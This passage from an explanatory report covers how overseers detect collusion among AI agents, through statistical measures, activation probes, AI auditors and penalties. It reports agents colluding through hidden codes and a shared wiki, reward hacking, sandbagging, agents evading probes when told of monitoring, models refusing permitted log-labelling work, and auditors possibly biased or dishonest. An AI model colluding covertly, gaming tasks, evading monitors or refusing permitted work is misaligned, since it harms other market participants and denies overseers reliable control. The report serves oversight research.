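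Mutual information is harder to interpret in markets. The actions of honest growers' agents that all react to the same frost will have high mutual information without any contact between the agents. A stable cartel's actions may have none. If both growers bring 22.5 crates every day, their mutual information is zero because neither one's action varies, but the price index would give that cartel a score of 1. The two measures are most useful together, and a monitor should account for shared news and costs before treating related actions as suspicious.

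Mutual information between two agents can also miss patterns that only the group has. Suppose two delivery agents each choose a morning or afternoon slot at random, and their vans block each other if they pick the same one. You need to know both choices to tell whether the vans will block each other, because one choice alone gives no information about it. Information available only from the parts together is called synergistic. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish it from redundant information, which several parts each provide, and unique information, which only one part provides.

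*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used synergy to test whether language models act as a group. Ten agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk to each other and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better by taking on different roles.

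One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members. Let V be the group's error and Xₖ the guess of agent k. The measure is

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The measure is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of what the individual guesses predict. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent made which guess, to test whether coordination depended on stable roles. Others shifted the agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the other agents' guesses.

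Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under three conditions and found signs of synergy in all of them. But the guesses of three agents together reliably helped predict the group's next error only when agents had distinct personas and were told to think about what the others might do. Three other models of similar ability also showed synergy, while a small Llama model mostly failed to coordinate.

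These tests are far from ready to serve as alarms. The evidence for synergy was very strong across hundreds of groups, but only about 3.5% of individual groups showed significant synergy at the 5% level when tested against shuffled data. Chance would produce about that many, so an overseer watching a single group would have learned almost nothing from the test. Synergy is also not a sign of harm, since these agents were coordinating on their assigned task.

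The tests may also miss some collusion. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned agents provide only redundant information, and that redundancy can make the measure above negative even when synergy exists. This matters for groups made of copies of one model. When Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices to the penny, their prices were highly redundant.

### A test on real records

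Real records bring further problems. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) analysed the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board, testing whether pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours came from different agents more often than chance would predict. The first analysis found that they did, and the result was highly significant. But the program had already excluded every pair of edits by the same agent, so it would have given this result for any data.

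After Murtuza corrected the error, the result reversed: 89% of the pairs came from different agents, significantly less than random labels would produce. The main pattern was single agents making several edits in a row. The result also depended on leaving out a few pages that almost every visitor edited, such as the front page. Including eight of these increased the number of pairs from about 27,000 to 557,000.

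Yet the agents were clearly cooperating. They left each other answers, deadlines and requests for help in about 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the total. Murtuza's first search had found only 33 because it used words such as "message" and "reply", while the agents wrote "relay", "cohort" and "R3 confirmed". Murtuza got the larger count by searching for a list of such terms, and checked a sample of the flagged edits but did not estimate how many the search missed. Reading the messages revealed far more than the timing of the edits did, the reverse of what happened with Anthropic's price-matching agents.

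### Telling conflict, free-riding and collusion apart

An overseer needs to know what kind of problem it has found, because the remedies differ. Free-riding means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing a fair share. It often looks like collusion or conflict from a distance, since the group does worse in each case, but the details differ:

| Problem | Signs in actions | Signs in messages | Innocent explanation to check |
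|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Agents undo each other's work or retaliate, and both sides lose | Threats and accusations | Someone gave them incompatible jobs by mistake |
| Free-riding | One agent does less than it could and still shares the benefit | Broken promises and false claims of credit | The agent lacked the skill, time or access |
| Collusion | Some agents gain together at others' expense | Private agreements, or nothing at all | Costs or other conditions changed for everyone |

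In the lettuce market, a price war would produce a very low index. If both growers bring 45 crates, the price falls to 10, neither earns anything and the index is −2. A fall in costs could not explain an index this low, because even if lettuce cost nothing to supply, honest competition would give a price of about 33 and an index of −0.44.

Free-riding concerns one agent's contribution. In Colosseum's software task, an auditor could look for an agent that claims no job while one it could easily do goes unclaimed, and calculate how much the group lost. Nakamura and colleagues did not test this, but their scoring rule would allow it. Whether free-riding is bad depends on the group. If a grower secretly brings 33.75 crates while its cartel partner sticks to 22.5, it is free-riding on the cartel, but customers benefit because the price falls from 55 to 43.75.

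### What a monitor cannot see across organisations

All these methods work best when one organisation runs every agent. In its call for research, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for methods that still work when the agents have different principals and a monitor sees only part of what they do.

An auditor who sees only one side of a market may be unable to identify collusion. For example, a grower with a cost of 10 would bring 22.5 crates as its share of a full cartel, but it would bring the same amount as its best honest response to a rival that brings 45. The auditor needs the rival's quantity, or at least the market price, to tell these cases apart. Measuring mutual information likewise requires records of both agents' actions, and measuring overall regret requires a goal that everyone shares. Competing firms have no such goal, and they usually keep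 their costs and instructions secret.

A marketplace operator can see more because it has every bid, but it cannot read messages that agents exchange elsewhere or look inside other companies' models. Ghanem (2026) proposes a monitor for this situation in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. It would combine several weak signals: whether agents' outputs are related to outcomes over repeated runs, whether it matters which agent did what, and unusual patterns in wording, timing and tool use. It would then use harmless cases to set the threshold. Ghanem has not yet measured how well this works, and argues that no monitor of this kind could detect agents that exchange little enough hidden information.

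Organisations could agree to share some of the missing evidence. For example, growers could let an independent auditor see their costs without showing them to each other, which would have cleared them of collusion after the frost. The auditor would still have to check the figures, since a cartel can inflate its reported costs to justify its prices.

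## Can looking inside the models reveal hidden coordination?

Colluding agents can send innocent-looking messages and set plausible prices. But a language model computes many intermediate numbers while it writes, and whoever runs the model can record them. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) combine these records from several agents to look for collusion that might not show in any single agent's records. They call this approach multi-agent interpretability.

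### From activations to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), has 64 layers with 5,120 activations per token in each. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, but a program can learn which patterns occur when the model is in a particular state, such as when it is writing something false.

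A linear probe is one of the simplest programs of this kind. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ,

where the z's are the activations, put on a common scale, and the w's are the weights. With only two activations and weights of 0.8 and −0.6, an agent with activations of 2 and −1 would score 2.2, and an agent with activations of 0.5 and 1 would score −0.2.

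The weights come from labelled examples. Rose and colleagues secretly told two of four agents to steer a committee decision, then had all four debate it. They recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages and labelled them "colluder" or "honest". Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then found the weights that best separated the two groups. A new agent gets a high score if its activations resemble those of the colluders. More elaborate probes mostly did worse on unfamiliar tasks.

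### Why the monitor has to compare agents

A probe's score for one agent is hard to interpret alone, because a colluder may look only slightly unusual and a tense topic may raise everyone's score. Suppose a probe scores three growers' agents as they discuss tomorrow's deliveries. The gap in the last column is the average of the two highest scores minus the lowest.

| Discussion | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average | Gap |
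|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, all honest | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Agents 1 and 2 collude | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.65 |
| Heated, all honest | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.15 |

The average score is the same for the colluders as for the calm, honest group, so a monitor that used it would miss them. If the monitor used the highest single score, any threshold low enough to catch the colluders would also flag the heated discussion. Only the gap between scores identifies the colluders without flagging the other groups. But if all three agents colluded, their scores might rise together, as they do in the heated discussion, and the gap would stay small.

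Rose and colleagues test five ways of combining what they record from a group of four:

| Method | What it computes | Collusion it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score | At least one colluder stands out |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest | Two agents collude and both follow through |
| Asymmetry Probe | A second classifier's verdict on the variance, range, split and average of the scores | The scores are uneven, but no agent need stand out |
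| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier's verdict on every agent's full activations, listed from most to least suspicious | Colluding changes much of an agent's internal state, beyond what the probe reads |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between agents' activations, without any probe | Agents pass hidden signals |

Activation Alignment measures how similar two agents' activations are by treating each agent's list of activations as a vector and taking the angle between the two. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and the method averages it over all pairs of agents. An agent that decodes a hidden signal in a text uses the text differently from one that only reads it, so their activations should be less similar. In other kinds of collusion, the similarity sometimes rises and sometimes falls, so a fixed rule does poorly.

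Deception Split has a different weakness, since it assumes that exactly two agents collude. Mohsin and Rahman instead compare every possible subgroup C with the remaining agents R:

S(C) = (average of C − average of R) / √(1/|C| + 1/|R|),

where |C| and |R| are the numbers of agents in each. The monitor suspects the subgroup with the highest value. In the second row of the growers' table, agents 1 and 2 together get 1.35, while the next best subgroup, agent 1 alone, gets 0.73.

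### How well probes transfer to new tasks

NARCBench, the benchmark that Rose and colleagues built, tests whether a probe trained on one kind of collusion can detect another. It has three tiers, each with four agents to a group, and every scenario runs both with and without collusion:

- Core contains 50 committee decisions from 17 fields, such as medicine and insurance. It supplies the training examples.
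- Transfer contains 36 scenarios of six kinds, such as slipping a flaw past code reviewers, talking up a stock or slanting a news story.
- Stego contains 20 sessions of blackjack. One agent counts cards and tells a partner when to bet high, using a code hidden in ordinary table talk.

On Core, Rose and colleagues tested the probes on fields left out of training, and the best methods separated colluding from honest groups perfectly. On the other two tiers, they tested probes trained only on Core. The table uses the same measure as before, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

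| Model | Transfer, best method | Transfer, average of five | Stego, best method | Stego, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The "best method" columns overstate how well an overseer would do against a new kind of collusion, because the overseer would not know which method to trust. For GPT-OSS-20B in blackjack, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 and Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The same method's score also varied between tasks. With Qwen3-32B, Peak Suspicion was perfect on code review but scored 0.32 when colluders tried to get flawed code through a software release process.

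A method can score high on this measure and still miss most colluding groups when false alarms are kept rare. On Transfer, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false alarm rate of 1%, and that figure is rough because there were only 36 honest runs. Collusion on Transfer was even harder to detect in larger groups. When two of eight Qwen3-32B agents colluded, the best score was 0.64, although detection in blackjack stayed almost perfect.

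Blackjack seems to be the clearest case for looking inside the models, but the probes' advantage in this test was that they could recognise a scheme nobody had described to them. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, reading the table talk for anything suspicious without being told what to look for, flagged every session, including the honest ones. Given a description of card counting and some example transcripts, the same model caught all 20 colluding sessions without a false alarm. When it saw only committee examples like those used to train the probes, it caught 11 of the 20.

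### Does the probe detect collusion or the instruction to collude?

In NARCBench, every colluder has received a secret instruction to collude and no honest agent has. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent then decides. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording of the instructions and giving all four agents the same final question. But the secret instruction remained in the colluders' context (the text a model takes into account as it writes) and could still affect their activations.

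Mohsin and Rahman tested this with agents that received the instruction and refused it. They trained a probe on the smaller Qwen3-14B, following the NARCBench recipe. It scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is about chance. Their version of AcMAS, another published detector that reads activations, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They then trained a better probe by including refusers among the honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but the refusers' context contained a note saying that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, and rescored the same public messages, the result fell to 0.61. In a code-review task and with two other models, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe had never been trained on contexts without these texts.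 Still, most of its success seems to have come from detecting the instruction. The subgroup search identified the colluders exactly when it used this probe's scores, but that mostly shows which agents had received the instruction.

The activations do contain some information about the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave other agents the same instruction, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to tell colluders from refusers. The probe scored 0.73 at this task after they removed the instruction. It caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%, and more training examples did not help.

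Another experiment suggests that the models use the pattern the better probe detects. Mohsin and Rahman erased that pattern from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, and collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random pattern did not reduce collusion. But adding the probe's pattern to refusers did not make them collude, so the pattern may represent having a collusive goal more than deciding to act on it.

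An operator who can record agents' activations can usually read their instructions too, so would not need a probe to find an obvious order to collude. A probe could still help if an attacker had slipped the order into a document, or if an agent had picked up the goal in training. To test the second case, Mohsin and Rahman trained the model to have a collusive goal that did not appear in any instruction. The better probe ranked agents with this goal above honest ones almost perfectly (0.995), but at its old threshold it also flagged between 21% and 28% of honest runs. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the colluding runs. Both probes may have responded to traces of the training text instead of the goal.

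### The shortage of real examples

The evidence for probes is weakest for collusion that nobody asked for, which is the kind overseers most need to detect. Rose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2026) in which two agents check each other's work, but a bug cuts their messages too short for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, such as approving work it could not verify. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best, Sorted Concatenation, scored 0.73. Some of the agents counted as colluding may simply have judged badly, in which case their labels would be wrong. Mohsin and Rahman's better probe scored 0.50 on the openly colluding agents that a word-counting program had detected well.

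Collecting better examples is slow. Rose and colleagues recreated one part of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents could find a request for help on a message board and post a solution. In 1,152 runs with groups of four GPT-OSS-120B agents, only four agents posted a solution. OpenAI's records from July contain hundreds of real cases, but they come from a single incident and mostly from one model that researchers can no longer use.

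Agents may also learn to hide from probes. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents about the monitoring and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts their monitor caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the monitor's threshold recovered much of the loss. They did not test agents trained to defeat a probe, and such agents could be much harder to catch.

### Who can look inside the models

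Reading activations requires control of the computers that run the model, or a copy of its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have this access to their own models and can give it to outside evaluators. Anyone who runs an open-weight model also has it, but a company that rents a closed model over the internet does not. All the models in these experiments are open-weight and much less capable than the best closed ones. Probes did best on the largest of the four NARCBench models and worst on the smallest, but four models from different developers are too few to show that detection improves with capability.

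In the vegetable market, the hotel chain's agent might run on Anthropic's Claude and a grower's agent on an OpenAI model. Each developer could then probe only its own model, and the marketplace operator couldn't probe either one. If both agents ran on Claude, Anthropic could compare them, but only if it knew that the two customers' agents were dealing with each other.

Rival developers could pool either the activations or the probe scores. Pooling activations would be difficult, because different models produce lists of activations of different lengths, and the same position in two lists need not mean the same thing. Qwen3-32B has 5,120 activations per token in each layer and GPT-OSS-120B has 2,880. When Rose and colleagues applied a probe from one to the other, they cut the longer list short and treat the result as exploratory. Sharing raw activations could also expose customers' data and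 details of the model.

Scores would be easier to share. Peak Suspicion, Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe need only one number per agent, so each developer could run its own probe and send the result to an independent auditor. The developers would have to agree on a common scale, such as how far an agent's score lies above that of a typical honest message. They would also have to tell the auditor which agents were interacting, giving it a privileged view of many firms' business. The auditor would need a way to check that nobody had lowered a score before sending it. It is also uncertain how well scores from different models would combine, because Rose and colleagues built each group from copies of a single model.

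## How often are AI monitors wrong, and what do their errors cost?

Harmful cases are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the operator of the vegetable market checks 100,000 interactions between agents, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The monitor then raises 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real.

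More generally, let b be the share of cases that are harmful, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

When harmful interactions are rare, lowering the false alarm rate helps far more than catching a larger share of them. Catching all 100 harmful interactions would barely improve the share of alarms that are real, bringing it to one in eleven. A false alarm rate of 5% would reduce that share to one in 54. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just below 0.1%.

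Somebody then has to check the alarms. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts work out what went wrong in 184 failed runs by groups of agents, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes a run. At that pace, one person would need about 500 hours to check the operator's 1,094 alarms, though many false alarms would probably be quicker to dismiss.

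### How well AI auditors read agents' logs

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as auditors of other agents' logs. The auditors looked for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score on a task) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can). The logs came from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 agent runs, some of them reviewed by hand.

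At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' summary of the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. For the ratio to be even that low at this false alarm rate, about 3% or 4% of runs would have to be bad. If only 0.1% were bad, as in the market, an auditor that caught 98% of them would raise about 51 false alarms for each real catch.

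The sandbagging result is less well supported than the reward hacking result. METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging and found none it could confirm, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built underperforming models and another tried to find them, but the second team could not reliably tell them from harmless ones.

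METR's own monitors also needed to read an agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, and a marketplace operator rarely sees that reasoning. Reward hacking, by contrast, was usually visible in the code the agent wrote. All these runs involved agents working alone, and monitors that watch agents one at a time catch less when harmful work is spread across several agents.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where an overseer must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An overseer who knows an auditor's error rates can correct the total number of alarms for them, even without knowing which alarms are wrong. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of bad runs, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 6.5% of all runs. The true share of bad runs is then about (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2%. But if the false alarm rate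 is really 6%, the estimate drops to 0.7%, so the overseer has to know that rate precisely.

AI auditors are improving quickly on some tasks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many known errors AI models could find in policy research papers. The best models found about 30% early in 2025 and 99% by July 2026. These figures don't measure false alarms, and errors in papers aren't deliberately hidden, as an agent's misconduct might be. The most capable models may also refuse to do the work. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label Hall and Thompson's logs, although a different prompt might have changed that.

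### METR's AI assistants

METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in using about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed other agents. The model usage was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, and METR covered it with free credits. OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold during the investigation.

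The assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One missed a large part of the data for a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR took some time to notice these mistakes and expects others remain.

Some of the errors were biased toward the agents' point of view. The assistants often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and METR worries that its report may be too charitable to the agents because of this. METR also could not rule out that its assistants were lying and not just careless. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much in the time available.

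*How good are slop vestigators* tests how much of an investigation AI models can do alone. Twelve models received the logs of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board, and had to explain what had happened. Most of the score depended on how many of 38 findings from the human investigation they reproduced, and they got no credit for discovering anything the human investigators had missed. Opus 5 scored highest, at 51.5%, although in several of its runs an older model took over after Opus 5 refused to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours, so lack of time explains some of what the models missed.

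OpenAI's models were less likely than others to trace the agents to an AI company. They also tended not to when the researchers altered the logs to point to Anthropic, which suggests that an auditor can consistently make the same error without a motive such as loyalty to its developer.

### Why a second monitor helps less than it should

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 1%. If they fail on the same cases, they both miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the cases in between. With error rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation of ρ between the errors, the share of cases on which both fail is

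p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7% in this example. That correlation is realistic, because Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.25 to 0.28 when 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true.

Correlated errors do even more damage when the second monitor is used to filter out false alarms. The market operator could add another monitor with the same error rates as the first, and investigate only when both raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, the operator would be left with about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones. With a correlation of 0.3, it would have about 92 real alarms and 307 false ones, so fewer than one in four would be real.

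Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly should agree on 82% of them, since both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their CAPA score is 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. CAPA also accounts for how confident the models are, and on questions with several options it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

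Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. These were multiple-choice tests of models from early 2025 or before, and the researchers could not establish what caused the similarity.

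Large panels of models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

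Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more such judges could never raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a panel of independent judges. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Some of the sentences were so ambiguous that people also disagreed about them, but Kohli found that question difficulty explained little of the gap between this panel and an independent one.

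Choosing monitors from different developers may do little to reduce the errors they share. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. The individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, so a different but less accurate partner can leave the pair no better off. An overseer should therefore test candidate monitors together on known cases and count what both miss. None of these experiments had models read agents' logs, so it is still uncertain how often monitors would share errors on that task.

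Researchers can find some shared errors without using cases where the right answer is already known. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both claims in the same pair, they share an error. The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

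### Telling collusion from cooperation

All these error rates depend on someone being able to say which cases are harmful. This can be difficult with groups of agents, because people usually want agents to cooperate. Two growers' agents that agree never to sell lettuce below 55 form a cartel, but two agents selling for the same farm may send identical messages while following their owner's price list. To tell these cases apart, a monitor needs information about whom each agent acts for and what those principals have allowed, which the messages may not contain.

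Sometimes even the principals would be unsure whether their agents had acted properly. Suppose the hospital's and the caterer's agents place a joint order to get a bulk discount. Both principals save money and the growers earn less. This could be sensible purchasing or an abuse of buying power, depending on the size of the buyers and the rules of the market, and two careful reviewers could disagree.

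Most posts on the message board at OpenAI concerned cheating, but METR found that some agents worked together on the intended solutions to their tasks. Neither was allowed, but a researcher told METR that the agents' training in collaboration might explain why they took on assignments from one another. A ban on all contact would have been enough for this test, but it would be useless for a team whose members have to talk.

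An AI auditor can misjudge whether an action was authorised. One of METR's assistants suggested that a malicious action might be less worrying because other agents on the message board had approved it, but those agents had no authority to approve anything. Giving auditors a list of who may authorise what would reduce such mistakes, but it would not cover cases the principals had never considered.

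Uncertain labels also limit how precisely a monitor's error rates can be measured. METR estimates that 6% of the MALT runs it presumed harmless without checking are mislabelled. It tested its monitors only on reviewed runs, because that many labelling errors would make it hard to measure a false alarm rate of 1%.

### Finding the agent responsible

After confirming a failure, an overseer has to work out which agent or handover caused it. Zhang and colleagues look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the contractor's flight example, the chatbot left out who was travelling, and the booking agent guessed instead of asking. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the wrong booking, but the chatbot's is the decisive error because it came first. For repairing the system, the useful finding is that the handover had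 no field for the traveller's details.

Some group failures have no decisive error. When every buyer's agent orders an extra week's vegetables and the market runs out by noon, changing any one order might not prevent the shortage. An auditor that must name a culprit will then pick one arbitrarily.

Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the decisive error in records of failed teams. Their best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. Scores have improved since. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude Opus 5 map which steps relied on which earlier ones, then trace the failure backwards. On teams that software had assembled, it named the right agent in 71.2% of cases and the right step in 55.2%. On a team that people had designed, the figures were 63.8%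 and 29.3%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, but there too the models found the agent much more often than the step.

Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, partly because there are few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that the average record in these tests involves 3.6 agents in the first group and 5.7 in the second. In the second group, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason, which is a poor basis for a penalty that the agent's principal may contest.

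Some reported skill at finding the step where an agent failed may come from the way researchers label the data. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most of the agents had given up, and in such cases researchers by convention label a step near the end as the failure. Only 66 of the 596 failures contained a step that demonstrably made success impossible, and on those the rule did little better than chance. Several published methods beat such rules on other data.

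### What the error rates mean for penalties

An overseer can let a monitor's alarm trigger a penalty automatically or have a person review it first. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, B the harm that acting on a real alarm prevents, and C the cost of acting on a false one. If nobody reviews the alarms, acting on all of them does more good than harm only when

pB > (1 − p)C.

In the market example, C has to be less than about a tenth of B. Holding a suspicious order for a minute may meet this condition. Expelling the hospital's agent probably would not, because most expelled agents would have done nothing wrong and their principals would lose their supplies.

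Penalties are riskier still because the overseer may blame the wrong agent. If one alarm in twelve is real, and the overseer then identifies the right agent 71% of the time, only about one penalty in sixteen would fall on an agent that caused harm. Honest agents that trade often are especially likely to set off false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, an honest agent has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 interactions. A rule that expelled agents after a fixed number of alarms would mostly remove those that trade most.

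When penalties are serious, then, a monitor is better used to decide what people look at first. Naagarajan and Streif recommend this for their own detector, which ranks runs by how unusual the agent's internal states are. A ranking can be useful even when a monitor's yes-or-no verdicts are not, but some monitors fail at both. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model whether runs had failed, it classified 99% of them as failures, and its confidence ranked the runs no better than chance.

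Human reviewers also make errors. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers, and METR's investigators had to rely on summaries they could not fully check. A reviewer who decides on a penalty should therefore see the original messages and actions as well as the AI's account of them. The operator can also use reviewers' decisions to estimate how often its monitor is wrong in its own market. It needs that estimate to judge which responses do little enough harm when mistaken that it can automate them.

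## What can be done once a problem is detected?

An overseer that trusts an alarm can warn the agent, slow it down, require a person to approve its actions, fine it, suspend it or disconnect it for good. Each response has its own practical requirements:

| Response | Example in the vegetable market | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The operator tells a grower that its prices look coordinated | An agent or principal that changes course when told |
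| Slow down | The operator accepts one order a minute from a buyer's agent | Control of the channel the agent acts through |
| Demand human approval | A person at the hotel chain confirms each large order | Enough reviewers who understand what they are approving |
| Fine | The operator deducts money from a grower's sales | Money within the operator's reach, and an agent or principal that responds to losing it |
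| Suspend | A grower's agent cannot sell for a week | A lasting identity, so that the agent cannot return under another name |
| Disconnect | The operator revokes the agent's access permanently | A lasting identity, and someone to take over unfinished work |

Reid and colleagues call identity and logging foundational because other controls depend on them. They also note that deterrents such as dismissal don't apply to agents, whose identities are temporary. If a grower can register a new agent for 20, it will abandon the old one rather than pay a fine of 250. The operator could demand a deposit larger than the fine, or tie each agent to a person or company that stays liable for it. The operator also needs a log that the agents cannot alter. Without one, a grower can dispute any penalty, and the operator cannot tell first offences from repeat ones.

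### How large does a fine have to be?

In the lettuce market, each grower earns 900 a round by competing and 1,012.50 by colluding, so collusion gains each of them 112.50. Let p be the chance that the monitor catches a colluding grower in a given round, q its false alarm rate, and F the fine. A colluding grower then expects to earn 1,012.50 − pF, and an honest one 900 − qF. Honesty pays better when

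(p − q)F > 112.5.

False alarms make the fine a weaker deterrent because honest growers get fined too. If the monitor catches half of collusion (p = 0.5) and wrongly flags honest growers 5% of the time (q = 0.05), the fine must exceed 250, and a fine of that size takes an average of 12.50 a round from an honest grower. If the monitor catches only 10% of collusion, the fine must exceed 2,250, and an honest grower loses an average of 112.50 a round, as much as a grower gains by colluding. When p and q are equal, no fine deters collusion.

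*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler condition, in which p times the expected penalty must at least equal the gain from collusion. This leaves out false alarms and would put the fine at 225. With a false alarm rate of 5%, collusion would still be slightly more profitable under that fine. Both conditions assume that the overseer checks every round. If it checks only every tenth round, the fine has to cover ten rounds of gains, so it rises from 250 to 2,500.

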